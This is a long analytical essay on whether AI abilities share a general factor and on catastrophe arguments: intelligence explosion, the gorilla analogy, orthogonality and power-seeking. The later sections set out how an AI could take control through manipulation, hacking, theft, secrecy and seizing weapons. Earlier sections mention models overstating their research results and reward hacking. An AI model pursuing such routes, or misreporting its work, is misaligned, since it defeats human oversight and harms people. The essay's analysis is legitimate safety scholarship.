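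The account is simplified, but it fits Qwen's results on 240 questions. In 16 attempts at each question, the model used an average of 3.2 different strategies before reinforcement learning and 2.7 afterwards. About 13% of the attempts after training used a strategy that had not appeared in the attempts before training. The model may have learned something new, or it may only have used those strategies rarely before.

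### Which subjects benefit

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one of six subjects at a time. Mathematics, programming and science scores rose even when the training was on another subject. To improve at logic puzzles, predicting what a piece of code will do, or questions about tables, the models needed training on that subject. The researchers suggest that the models' earlier training included so much mathematics, code and science that practice on almost any subject helps them use what they learned from it.

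Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found a similar pattern in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, which they trained by reinforcement learning on 5,000 problems from one subject. The numbers are gains in percentage points:

| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
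| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on logic problems improved the model's mathematics about 70% as much as training on mathematics problems did. Since even puzzles helped this much, much of the gain may come from learning to finish an answer and present it properly, which would weaken the evidence for the deep hypothesis. The model's scores on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test with four options per question, support this suspicion. They rose from about 10% to 20% after training on mathematics, but guessing would have scored 25%.

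Training on logic raised the model's score on logic problems from 21% to 98%, while training on other subjects never raised it above 33%. The logic problems were all puzzles about who is lying and who is telling the truth, so the model may have learned little more than a method for solving that kind of puzzle.

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 40,000 problems in mathematics, programming, or fields that depend on knowledge, such as law and medicine. Training on mathematics improved programming, but training on either mathematics or programming made the model worse at the knowledge tests. Training on the knowledge problems made it better at mathematics but also worse at the knowledge tests. Hu and colleagues suggest that loosely structured reasoning contains the skills that mathematics needs. The knowledge tests may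 also require specialist facts that the training problems didn't supply.

They also compared 18 published models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, scores rose by 2.9 percentage points in the subjects this training covered and fell by 3.2 points in other subjects. This comparison is weak evidence about transfer, because eight of the 18 models got worse even in the subjects their training covered. Without the two largest gains, the average change in those subjects is slightly negative.

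### Practice at games and agent tasks

Games are a better test of broad transfer, because skill at a game is less obviously related to most benchmarks. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train copies of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 games, 100 mathematics problems or 100 programming problems. They then tested the copies and the untrained model on 3,100 reasoning problems of other kinds. The untrained model got 56.0% right, the copy trained on programming 59.0%, the mathematics copy 62.3% and the games copy 63.5%.

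Games led mathematics by only 1.2 points (95% interval 0.4 to 2.0), and a hundred mathematics problems is not many. The reasoning problems also included some games. The changes on harder tests of mathematics and software engineering were inconclusive. Still, the model improved at algebra by playing games, which a strict version of the contingent hypothesis would not predict. *Play to Generalize* (2025) reports a similar result for a model that handles images. After training on Snake and a task about rotated objects, the model did better at Atari games it had never played and at reasoning about pictures.

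Training on agent tasks had the opposite result. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, in one of four simulated settings: an online shop, a household, a laboratory and a puzzle about pushing boxes. The model's success in settings other than the one it had just practiced fell in 16 of 18 comparisons. For example, training on the box puzzle raised success at that puzzle by 36 percentage points but lowered success at shopping from 34% to 15%.

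The shopping skill may have been easy to lose because it was new. The original model almost never succeeded in the shop, and a short period of training had brought it to 34%. The researchers reduced the losses by adding irrelevant details, such as the color of a wall, to the descriptions the model saw during training. Combined success in the other settings was 6% to 33% higher with these details than without them. Letting the model reason step by step also helped preserve its other skills.

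Practice at one task often improves others, so developers don't have to train every skill separately, but the effect is uneven and sometimes harmful. The experiments therefore fit neither hypothesis in its strict form. All these models are small by the standards of late 2026, and their training was short. The results are weak evidence about what happens when a developer trains a much larger model on much more text, which is the most likely source of a deep general ability.

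### Specialists against generalists

If specialists always beat generalists, as Kelly and Hoel suggest, the best system for each task should be one built for that task. Game programs used to fit this prediction. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, could only play Go. Its successor, AlphaZero, used the same method to learn Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, and it beat the strongest specialized programs. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so each network was still a specialist.

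In language, by contrast, general models began to beat specialized ones. Researchers once built separate systems for tasks such as translating a sentence or judging whether a review is favorable. Epoch AI recounts how these systems were then outperformed by models that had only learned to predict the next word of ordinary web text. The general models had far more data and computing power, but that difference doesn't matter to a company that just wants the better translation system.

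General models have not replaced every specialized system. AlphaFold, another DeepMind system, predicts the shapes of proteins and does little else, and its creators received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. In programming, Epoch AI mentions Cursor's Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, and OpenAI's Codex models. OpenAI builds Codex on a general language model, so it is a different kind of specialist from AlphaGo.

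Extra training in a subject doesn't always make a model better at it. Two of the models that Hu and colleagues tested had extra training in finance, and both scored almost four percentage points lower on finance tests than the general models they came from.

Yang and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They trained one copy of their model on mathematics, science and logic problems mixed together, and compared it with copies trained on one subject each:

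| | Mathematics | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists | 82.8% | 38.3% | 88.1% |
| One generalist, mixed training | 80.4% | 40.0% | 95.4% |
| One generalist, science then mathematics then logic | 78.2% | 27.0% | 63.8% |

With mixed training, the generalist did slightly worse than the mathematics specialist and better than the other two. When the subjects came one after another in the order shown, it did worse than all three. Hoel is right that learning one task can damage performance on another, but in this case mixing the problems avoided most of the damage. The generalist trained on mixed problems probably had more training than any specialist, so the result doesn't show that a generalist would do better with the same amount of training.

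### How uneven the best systems are

The AI systems of late 2026 have solved famous open problems in mathematics, yet some still can't reliably tell when they don't know a fact. Artificial Analysis takes the factual questions that a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. In October and November 2026 the rate ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A model with a higher rate doesn't necessarily know less, but its users are less likely to find out when it doesn't know something.

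A model's performance on a long task can also depend on how the task is presented. In Craftax, a computer game, the player has to explore nine floors, gather materials, make tools and prepare for fights. Creus Castanyer and colleagues gave the game to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in three formats. It earned 11.4% of the maximum reward on average with a map made of text symbols, 3.7% with pictures, and only 0.3% with the game's original text descriptions, which list where things are. A person who could play from the map could presumably make some progress with the pictures too. Haznitrama and colleagues also found that models did worse when puzzles came as pictures, but in Craftax the model did even worse with the text descriptions.

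This gap seems to be closing quickly. Sol reached 15.8% when it had the symbol map, the most reasoning time and software that kept notes for it. The newer GPT-6 Astra reached 51.4% under the same conditions, though the researchers ran it only once. But Craftax is a game on a screen, so progress at it is poor evidence about whether a robot can fold laundry.

Epoch AI proposes testing how deep the general dimension is by checking whether scores on an unusual new benchmark follow it. Outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. The games in *GlyphBench* come fairly close to being unusual, because Creus Castanyer and colleagues rewrote 303 of them from scratch, although the models have surely read about the originals. Qwen3.8-27B did better than the smaller, older Qwen3.5-4B on 270 of the 303. The deep hypothesis would predict this near-dominance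 over a wide range of games, but the comparison covers only two models from one company.

### Should AIs have a general factor at all?

In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander defended treating intelligence as a fairly unified concept, in machines as well as people. He gave the example of the SAT, the American college admission test, on which math and verbal scores correlate at 0.72. He granted that tutoring, diet or skill at taking tests might contribute to this correlation, but thought it still measured something real. He also argued that AI had advanced mostly through more computing power and data, which improve many abilities together.

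A critic replied with an imaginary "football quotient," the sum of a person's scores at skills such as dribbling and shooting. It would be useful for comparing people, and would even predict how well they play basketball. But if the test had a written part and a physical part, GPT-4 might score in the top 1% on the written part and be unable to take the physical one, while a trained monkey might manage some of the physical part and none of the written one. The critic thought that people have a general factor largely because they all have roughly the same architecture, with working vision, long-term memory, language and control of their bodies. AI systems can lack any of these. GPT-4 could pass a bar exam but could not represent a client over several meetings, because it had no long-term memory. The critic therefore thought that the question of whether GPT-3 is smarter than a self-driving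 car has no good answer.

The critic is right about GPT-3 and the car, since each can do things the other can't. But a general factor describes differences between people, so a shared architecture can't produce one on its own. Something that affects many abilities at once must also vary between people.

One reader of the exchange suggested that neurons may work somewhat better in some people than in others. All regions of a person's brain use much the same kind of neuron, so this would affect everything from vocabulary to reaction time. The reader expected the equivalent for AI to be the amount of computing power and the efficiency of the software. This fits language models well, because one network does all of a model's tasks, so making it bigger changes all of them together. The explanation doesn't work for comparing a language model with a self-driving car, because they don't share a network.

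The number of parameters can't fully explain the general factor in language models, since most of the factor remained after Kearns adjusted for it. But the number of parameters is a poor measure of the total computing power used to train a model, because developers can train two models of the same size on very different amounts of text.

Some of the critic's examples are also more dated than others. Developers now add memory, vision and tools to language models. In the Craftax experiments, for example, separate software kept notes on the model's plans and the places it had seen. The critic's reasoning implies that as more systems share the same parts, their scores should correlate across more kinds of tasks.

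## Catastrophe arguments that rank or measure intelligence

Writers warned about machines more intelligent than people long before anyone looked for a general factor in language models. Their catastrophe arguments, which conclude that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity or do comparable harm, often treat intelligence as one quantity. To check whether an argument depends on this assumption, we can write out its premises, replace "intelligence" with a profile of abilities, and see which steps still follow.

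### The intelligence explosion

Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would outdo every person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, so it could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and people would soon be far behind.

If we replace the single scale with a profile of abilities, Good's argument depends on only one of them, skill at designing AI systems. A machine that led the world in AI research but couldn't cook or tell a joke could start the same loop of machines designing better machines. Good's definition requires a machine to surpass every human at every intellectual activity, which is much more than his argument needs.

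The last step of the argument fails because "better" gives only an order, and a series of machines can keep improving forever while the total improvement stays small. If the first machine is 10% better at AI research than its designers, the second 5% better than the first, the third 2.5% better than the second, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. To conclude that machines will far surpass us, we need to know how large the improvements are, which requires a cardinal measure of research skill.

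The philosopher David Chalmers saw this difficulty in *The Singularity* (2010). His first version of the argument assumes that intelligence can be measured, and that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He admits that if the argument works on one measure, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure on which it fails. For example, one measure might score four successive machines 1, 2, 4 and 8, and another might score the same machines 1, 2, 3 and 4. The score doubles at each step on the first measure, but on the second the gains shrink from 100% to 50% to 33%.

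Chalmers then gives a version of the argument that doesn't rely on the notion of intelligence. It requires a capacity G, such as programming ability, that we can raise in a machine above our own level. An increase in G also has to bring at least a proportional increase in the G of the systems that can be built, so a system with twice as much G as another can build systems with at least twice as much G as the other can. Finally, G has to be linked to some capacity H that we care about, so that a large enough rise in G always brings a given rise in H. If we can build a system with 10% more G than we have, each generation adds at least another 10%, and 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase in G.

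The condition on G compares ratios, so it requires a cardinal scale with a true zero. The condition linking G to H is only ordinal, because it holds however either scale is stretched. It is also very weak, because H could rise by just one small step each time G grows a millionfold, so research skill could explode while the other powers barely moved.

#### From research skill to other powers

Chalmers says that H must correlate with G, but his argument is about systems far stronger than any existing model, while the correlations between benchmarks describe models that already exist. He adds that the correlation needs to hold only for some type of system that someone can build. He accepts that programming ability might grow enormously without much improvement in solving scientific or social problems, waging war or making peace. He calls this an open question, though he suspects that enough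 other abilities would also improve to make the explosion interesting.

The other powers could grow through transfer, where getting better at AI research makes a system better at other things, but the training experiments give only mixed support for this. Chalmers points out a second way: G doesn't have to correlate with H itself if it correlates with the ability to *create* systems that have H. An AI system that is good at AI research but useless at chemistry could train another system to be good at chemistry, as human developers do now. So the argument could work even if every skill needs separate training, provided that AI systems can do the training.

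Kelly's objection to "thinkism", his word for the belief that only a lack of thinking holds back progress, applies here too. He thinks no mind, however capable, could work out how cells age or produce a working fusion reactor just by thinking about existing results, because people learn such things through slow experiments. The objection is weak for skills that a computer can practice and check by itself, such as programming, but much stronger for biology, where an AI that was better at research would still have to wait for cells to grow.

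#### How fast the loop would run

In his 2014 book, Bostrom put the question of speed into an equation, which Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, examines:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. Once machines do most of the design work, optimization power grows along with their intelligence, and the outcome depends on what happens to recalcitrance. Suppose optimization power equals the machine's intelligence, I, which starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of one unit a year:

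| As I rises, recalcitrance | I after 1 year | I after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion (1/I) | Infinite | – |
| Stays the same | 2.7 | About 22,000 |
| Rises in proportion (I) | 2 | 11 |
| Rises with the square (I²) | 1.7 | 4.6 |

The first row shows hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time. Thorstad reports that in Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

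None of this works if we replace I with a profile of abilities, because a list of abilities has no single rate of change. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless we can put minds in a linear order. That is true, but a linear order isn't enough. Even with a single ability, using the logarithm of I would keep the order the same but turn the second row into a straight line.

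We can repair the equation by giving I a narrower meaning, such as the number of human researchers needed to match a system's output. This measure is cardinal and concerns only AI research.

Another option is to use speed, which already has a natural unit. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion," an argument he traces to Ray Solomonoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and then human-level machines take over the design of processors. The first doubling takes them two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, and all the doublings fit into four years. This version doesn't need any measure of intelligence, but it assumes that the machines can do the whole job and that factories speed up along with the designers. Chalmers grants that physical limits would stop the process at some point.

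### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach our level of it, but he disputes how much it will grow from there. He argues that it is extraordinary to claim an increase of several orders of magnitude, and that rapid growth often levels off. A famous 1960 model, for example, fitted hyperbolic growth to the world's population and predicted that it would become infinite by 2026.

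He also criticizes Chalmers's evidence for proportionate returns. Chalmers wrote that even a small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, seems to determine whether someone invents a computer or nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that it confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer. Using a profile fixes this confusion, because the argument is then only about design ability. But Thorstad points out that the example still fails, because it isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything.

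#### Whether harder ideas stop the loop

His most important objection is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s. The productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold from 1971 to 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies did far more research.

This would slow a loop, but the loop could still accelerate, depending on how quickly the ideas get harder. Suppose each doubling of an AI's research skill also doubles the research it gets done per month, and the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and all the rest happen within four years of the start. If each needs three times as much, the first three take 12, 18 and 27 months,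 and the process slows down.

Thorstad's own figures for chips imply that progress would have sped up a great deal if every doubling of chip capacity had also doubled the amount of research. Chip capacity doubled about every two years, so there were around 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014. Research productivity fell eighteenfold over that period, so each doubling took only about 14% more research than the one before. The amount of research didn't double with chip capacity because people did the research, and faster chips didn't make them faster. The calculation doesn't establish whether AI research follows the same pattern, but it shows that falling productivity alone doesn't rule out an explosion.

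#### Bottlenecks

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If we can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. He expects chip plants, energy and the laws of physics to slow AI progress in this way. For example, some transistors are already only about ten atoms wide.

An uneven profile of abilities limits how much a machine can speed up AI research. Epoch AI has listed over sixty tasks that go into research at a leading AI company, in six categories, and rates how far current AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5. Suppose there are sixty tasks that take equal time and must be done one after another. A system that does 54 of them instantly and leaves six to people makes the research ten times faster, however good it is at the 54. A fast loop of AI improving AI therefore requires a machine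 that can do nearly all the tasks in AI research, though it doesn't have to be better than people at everything.

#### Whether more computing power brings only steady gains

Thorstad's last objection is that exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear growth in performance. His examples are chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and models of oil reservoirs. He challenges his opponents to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially.

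This objection depends on the choice of scale as much as the arguments it challenges do. For example, chess ratings are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score ten times as much as the opponent, so a program that gains 400 points every few years multiplies its ratio against a fixed opponent by ten each time. Any measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers, can't grow exponentially for long.

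One measure now does grow exponentially. The research organization METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) puts it at about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by the spring of 2026, more than a thousandfold increase. This doesn't refute Thorstad's broader point, since spending on AI also grew very quickly over those years.

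*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a talk about the recent criticism, calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but considers it credible that self-improvement could change AI's abilities quickly enough to matter for safety. That seems about right. Growth doesn't have to be hyperbolic to be a safety concern, because a tenfold speedup of research for a year or two would already be difficult to manage.

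### Tests of AI research

Whether a loop can start depends on how good AI systems are at AI research, and several groups tested this in 2026. In October, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported on whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Neither had seen the method before. The models' write-ups also made the results sound better than they were. Two newer models did better but still fell short, even though they already knew about the method.

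The test covers a single invention. It also sets a high standard, because the human method worked well enough to publish, and most human attempts at a new method presumably don't.

Other results suggest the same, though. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a study in which agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing time, and they did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. In November, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reported that five models fell below target on 25 research challenges when given 12 hours for their experiments.

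Current models seem strong in engineering and weak in original research, and that kind of unevenness creates a bottleneck. The unevenness may not last. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by METR in November, say that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. That makes it harder to estimate how fast a loop would run, which requires a good measure of research skill.

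### Extending the line past Einstein

Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2008 that we overestimate how much people differ in intelligence. We imagine a village idiot at one end of the scale and Einstein at the other. He thinks they would be at almost the same point on a scale that included all possible minds. An AI that reaches the village idiot's level might therefore surprise us by passing Einstein's soon afterward.

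This argument needs more from a scale than Good's does, because comparing the distance between two people with the distance between people and other minds requires one cardinal scale for all of them. Chalmers defines superintelligence as a machine at least as far beyond the smartest human as that human is beyond a mouse, which has the same problem. Applying this definition to one ability at a time often makes no sense. For example, a mouse can't do algebra at all, so we can't say how many times better at it we are.

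The distance between two people also depends on what we measure. Einstein's brain was built much like anyone else's, which supports Yudkowsky. But his physics was far more advanced than the average person's, and Chalmers's example of Turing relies on that kind of difference. Both points can be true, because a small difference in brains can make a large difference in what people achieve.

If intelligence is a profile of skills, Yudkowsky's claim becomes a prediction that machines will cross the human range quickly in each skill. The record is mixed. Chess programs played at amateur level in the 1960s but didn't beat the world champion until 1997, while METR's time horizon went from minutes to hours in about two years. The prediction is worth taking seriously for some skills, but there is no general reason the human range has to be narrow.

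Many forecasts extrapolate an index instead of an imagined scale of intelligence. In 2017 Kelly complained that nobody had evidence of exponential growth in AI's intelligence, only in the resources that went into it. The time horizon now provides evidence of exponential growth in one kind of skill. It is a cardinal measure and doesn't require a ranking of all minds. If a model is equally likely to fail in each hour's worth of work, a 6-hour horizon implies a failure rate of about 11% per hour, and a 12-hour horizon about 6%. Each doubling of the horizon roughly halves the failure rate.

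But we can't extend this trend past human level in the sense Yudkowsky had in mind, because it measures tasks by the time a skilled person needs, and a task that no person can do has no such time. We can use this measure to forecast that models will soon do a month of human work, but we would need a different one to forecast that they will be a thousand times smarter than us.

The index that Ho and colleagues built for Epoch AI has no natural human level either, and a high score on it doesn't guarantee success at real work. Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). None of the models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee.

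The forecast date also depends on the weights in the index. If machines pass us at programming in 2025, at research in 2030 and at manual work in 2045, a forecaster can get almost any year in between by changing the weights. It would be more useful to ask when machines will pass us at a particular skill, and what they could do with it.

### The gorilla analogy

Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends mostly on what people do. The usual explanation is that people are smarter. If we build machines smarter than we are, the argument goes, our survival may come to depend on them in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem.

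The gorilla analogy needs only two comparisons, one between humans and gorillas and one between machines and humans. Each holds if one side does better on nearly all mental tasks, so the analogy doesn't need a single scale that also ranks other animals, such as the octopus. The first comparison is one of the easiest to make between species, because adult humans do better than other apes on nearly all mental tasks. The second is about machines that don't exist yet.

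The weak point in the argument is the claim that we control gorillas because we are smarter. People with brains much like ours lived for more than a hundred thousand years without endangering gorillas. They became a threat when their population was far larger and they had guns, farms and logging equipment. If human power is mostly cultural, as some researchers think, then being smarter was not enough to give us control over gorillas. Some human societies have also conquered others without being any smarter. And although we are smarter than rats, we haven't managed to get rid of them after centuries of trying.

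These facts are fairly damaging to the argument that a single brilliant machine would automatically take over. A brilliant human who grew up alone among gorillas wouldn't take over either. But these facts don't make AI in general look safe. Language models learn from a large part of what humanity has written, so they start with a culture. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answers critics who thought AI would lack a culture by saying that developers can simply build one in, by giving a machine a social environment that includes other intelligent systems. Machines might also pass on discoveries much faster than people do, since one system can copy another's files in seconds.

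In a cultural version of the analogy, a group that builds up and uses knowledge much faster than another may end up controlling the other. This requires comparing how fast the two groups learn, but not ranking individual minds. It is still only an analogy, and the two cases differ in some large ways. People design AI systems and own the buildings they run in, but gorillas had no such role in creating or sustaining humans.

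### Whether intelligence limits goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. If so, we can't count on a powerful machine to be good just because it is intelligent. In Bostrom's standard example, a superintelligence wants only to make paperclips and turns everything, including us, into them.

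The thesis doesn't require us to rank sets of abilities on a single scale, although the word "level" suggests one. We can restate it in terms of profiles, as the claim that more or less any set of abilities can go with more or less any goal.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct the case as two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of our control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think the first is true of general intelligence, which is like ours but greater, and the second is true of instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. If the senses differ, the conclusion doesn't follow.

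Müller and Cannon also argue that we can't use the same sense of intelligence in both premises. People can reflect on their goals and change them for ethical reasons, so a machine with greater general intelligence should be able to as well. A machine with only instrumental intelligence, on the other hand, might never become dangerous. A Go program deals only with the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to realize that it could win by bribing its opponent, or that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can look that far beyond the board wouldn't also realize that some things matter more than winning at Go.

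Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A paperclip maximizer can consider changing its goal, but it has to judge the change by its current standard, the number of paperclips. Switching to protecting ecosystems would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it won't switch. He allows for odd exceptions. If a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the machine adopted a new goal, and offered a huge number of paperclips if it did, switching would lead to more paperclips.

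In a footnote, Häggström effectively defines an increase in intelligence as dominance, so his defense of the argument does not require a single scale.

Another reply, Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, separates moral understanding from moral motivation. A superintelligence might write excellent papers on ethics and not care about doing what they recommend. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without feeling some motivation to avoid it. Dung answers that, on this view, a machine that says killing is wrong and then kills everyone wasn't making a sincere moral judgment, but that doesn't make it any less dangerous.

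Dung's evidence from AI is that reinforcement learning can make a system good at earning almost any reward its developers choose. In some video games, programs have learned to collect points by skillfully going around in circles without finishing the game. Dung admits that nobody knows whether this carries over to a system with very broad abilities. Some rewards may not be able to teach a machine to handle the real world. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If so, certain goals would tend to accompany certain abilities, even though other combinations are possible.

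The replies rebut the charge that the argument is invalid, because ethical reasoning can be one of a machine's abilities without determining the machine's goals. But they are most convincing for a machine with one fixed goal, and people don't seem to be like that. Häggström himself doubts that people have final goals at all. Whether future AI systems will have them depends on how developers train those systems. The orthogonality thesis can't settle this, because it covers only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible.

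Müller and Cannon's first premise is also stronger than the danger requires. Dung notes that an AI might overpower humanity without being a superintelligence, if it were better than us in some strategically important domains. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious, perhaps even catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly.

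## Catastrophe arguments that need only particular abilities

If an AI could overpower humanity without being better than us at everything, people who warn about AI should specify which abilities it would need, as some already do in several well-known arguments.

### Seeking power

The most detailed of them comes from a philosopher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides it into six premises about what will happen by 2070:

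1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems of this kind that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of them will seek power in ways that together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
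5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be.

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking and persuasion. It engages in agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans for reaching its objectives. AlphaZero does this when it plays chess, but a thermostat doesn't. A system has strategic awareness if its model covers what it could gain from power over people and the real world. AlphaGo lacks this because it models only the Go board.

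Of the three properties, only advanced capability requires a system to outperform people, and only at particular tasks. None of the premises requires adding abilities into a single score, so we can replace "intelligence" with a profile of abilities throughout. Carlsmith thinks one mind can be more intelligent than another even though intelligence has many dimensions, just as a mansion can be a better home than a shack. But he invites readers who dislike the word to read it as "cognitive abilities" such as planning, learning and communicating.

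The drawback is that "some set of tasks" is vague. Carlsmith deliberately made this condition easy to meet, so it includes some systems that wouldn't be much of a threat. The argument therefore depends mostly on its later premises. In 2021 he put the probability of the first premise at about 65% and of all the premises together at about 5%, which implies roughly an 8% chance of catastrophe if such systems become possible. A year later he raised the overall figure to more than 10%.

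The fifth premise also requires AI to outperform stronger competition than the first does. An AI that outperforms the best human strategist may still lose to a government with an army and its own AI systems. To disempower humanity, AI systems would have to beat organized, well-equipped people, though Carlsmith notes that many competing systems could do this without any one of them ruling the world.

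### Which abilities would be enough

Bostrom's 2014 book lists six abilities that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, explains that he counts an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilization. That is a much higher standard than Carlsmith's, but it still applies to one ability at a time.

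| Ability | What an AI could use it for | What might replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Improving its own intelligence | Gaining abilities it lacks | Getting human researchers to do it |
| Strategy | Reaching distant goals against opposition | Probably nothing |
| Social manipulation | Escaping control and winning support | Money or threats |
| Hacking | Stealing money and computing power | Earning the money and renting the computers |
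| Technology research | Building weapons and surveillance systems | Seizing existing ones |
| Economic productivity | Paying for everything else | Theft |

Several of these substitutes appear in Carlsmith's discussion of how an AI might gain power. The first comes from a reader's comment in *Superintelligence 8: Cognitive superpowers*, the LessWrong copy of the reading group's discussion. The reader accepted that an AI's most important ability would be improving its own intelligence, but thought that great skill at manipulating people, or enough money, could achieve the same result.

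Because of such substitutes, AIs with many different ability profiles could be dangerous. Suppose an AI can get money by trading, by theft or by persuading a rich person, and each method has an independent 50% chance of working. It has an 87.5% chance of getting money, or 75% if it can't use one of the three methods. Now suppose the AI must also keep its plan secret, which has an independent 10% chance of working and no substitute. The whole plan then has a chance of just under 9%, and getting better at making money could raise that to 10% at most.

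An AI's weakness therefore blocks a takeover only if it affects something essential that has no substitute. Strategic judgment and secrecy are good candidates. Control of the physical world is another, since chip plants cost billions of dollars, much research needs laboratories, and large facilities are hard to hide. But physical control may become less of an obstacle as companies automate more factories, vehicles and weapons, because an AI that was good at hacking would then need fewer people to do physical work.

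According to the summary, Bostrom thinks an agent strong in only a few narrow areas could eventually take over much of the accessible universe. This is less alarming than it sounds, because he is describing a patient, careful agent with no opponents. People can respond to a narrow opponent by changing the rules. One reader worried about an AI that could beat the world only at finance or war. Another replied that if an AI started winning everything on the stock market, the world would close the electronic exchanges and make buyers sign on paper in person. That seems right about finance, but a country that is losing a war can't change the rules in this way.

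The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom compares a future AI and us to a human and a mouse, and Davis asks why the AI and we couldn't be more like an elephant and a mouse. Carlsmith similarly notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. This is a good objection to the claim that whoever is smarter ends up in charge, but it is weaker against Bostrom's list, because skills such as hacking and weapons research are direct ways of getting power.

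### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most pessimistic case in a 2025 book. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's central claim is that if anyone builds superhuman AI, the default outcome is that we lose control of it.

Their definition of intelligence doesn't require a single scale. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a supplement on the book's website, divides intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering events toward some outcome. The stock market predicts share prices better than almost any person, and the chess program Stockfish steers games toward checkmate, but neither can do what the other does.

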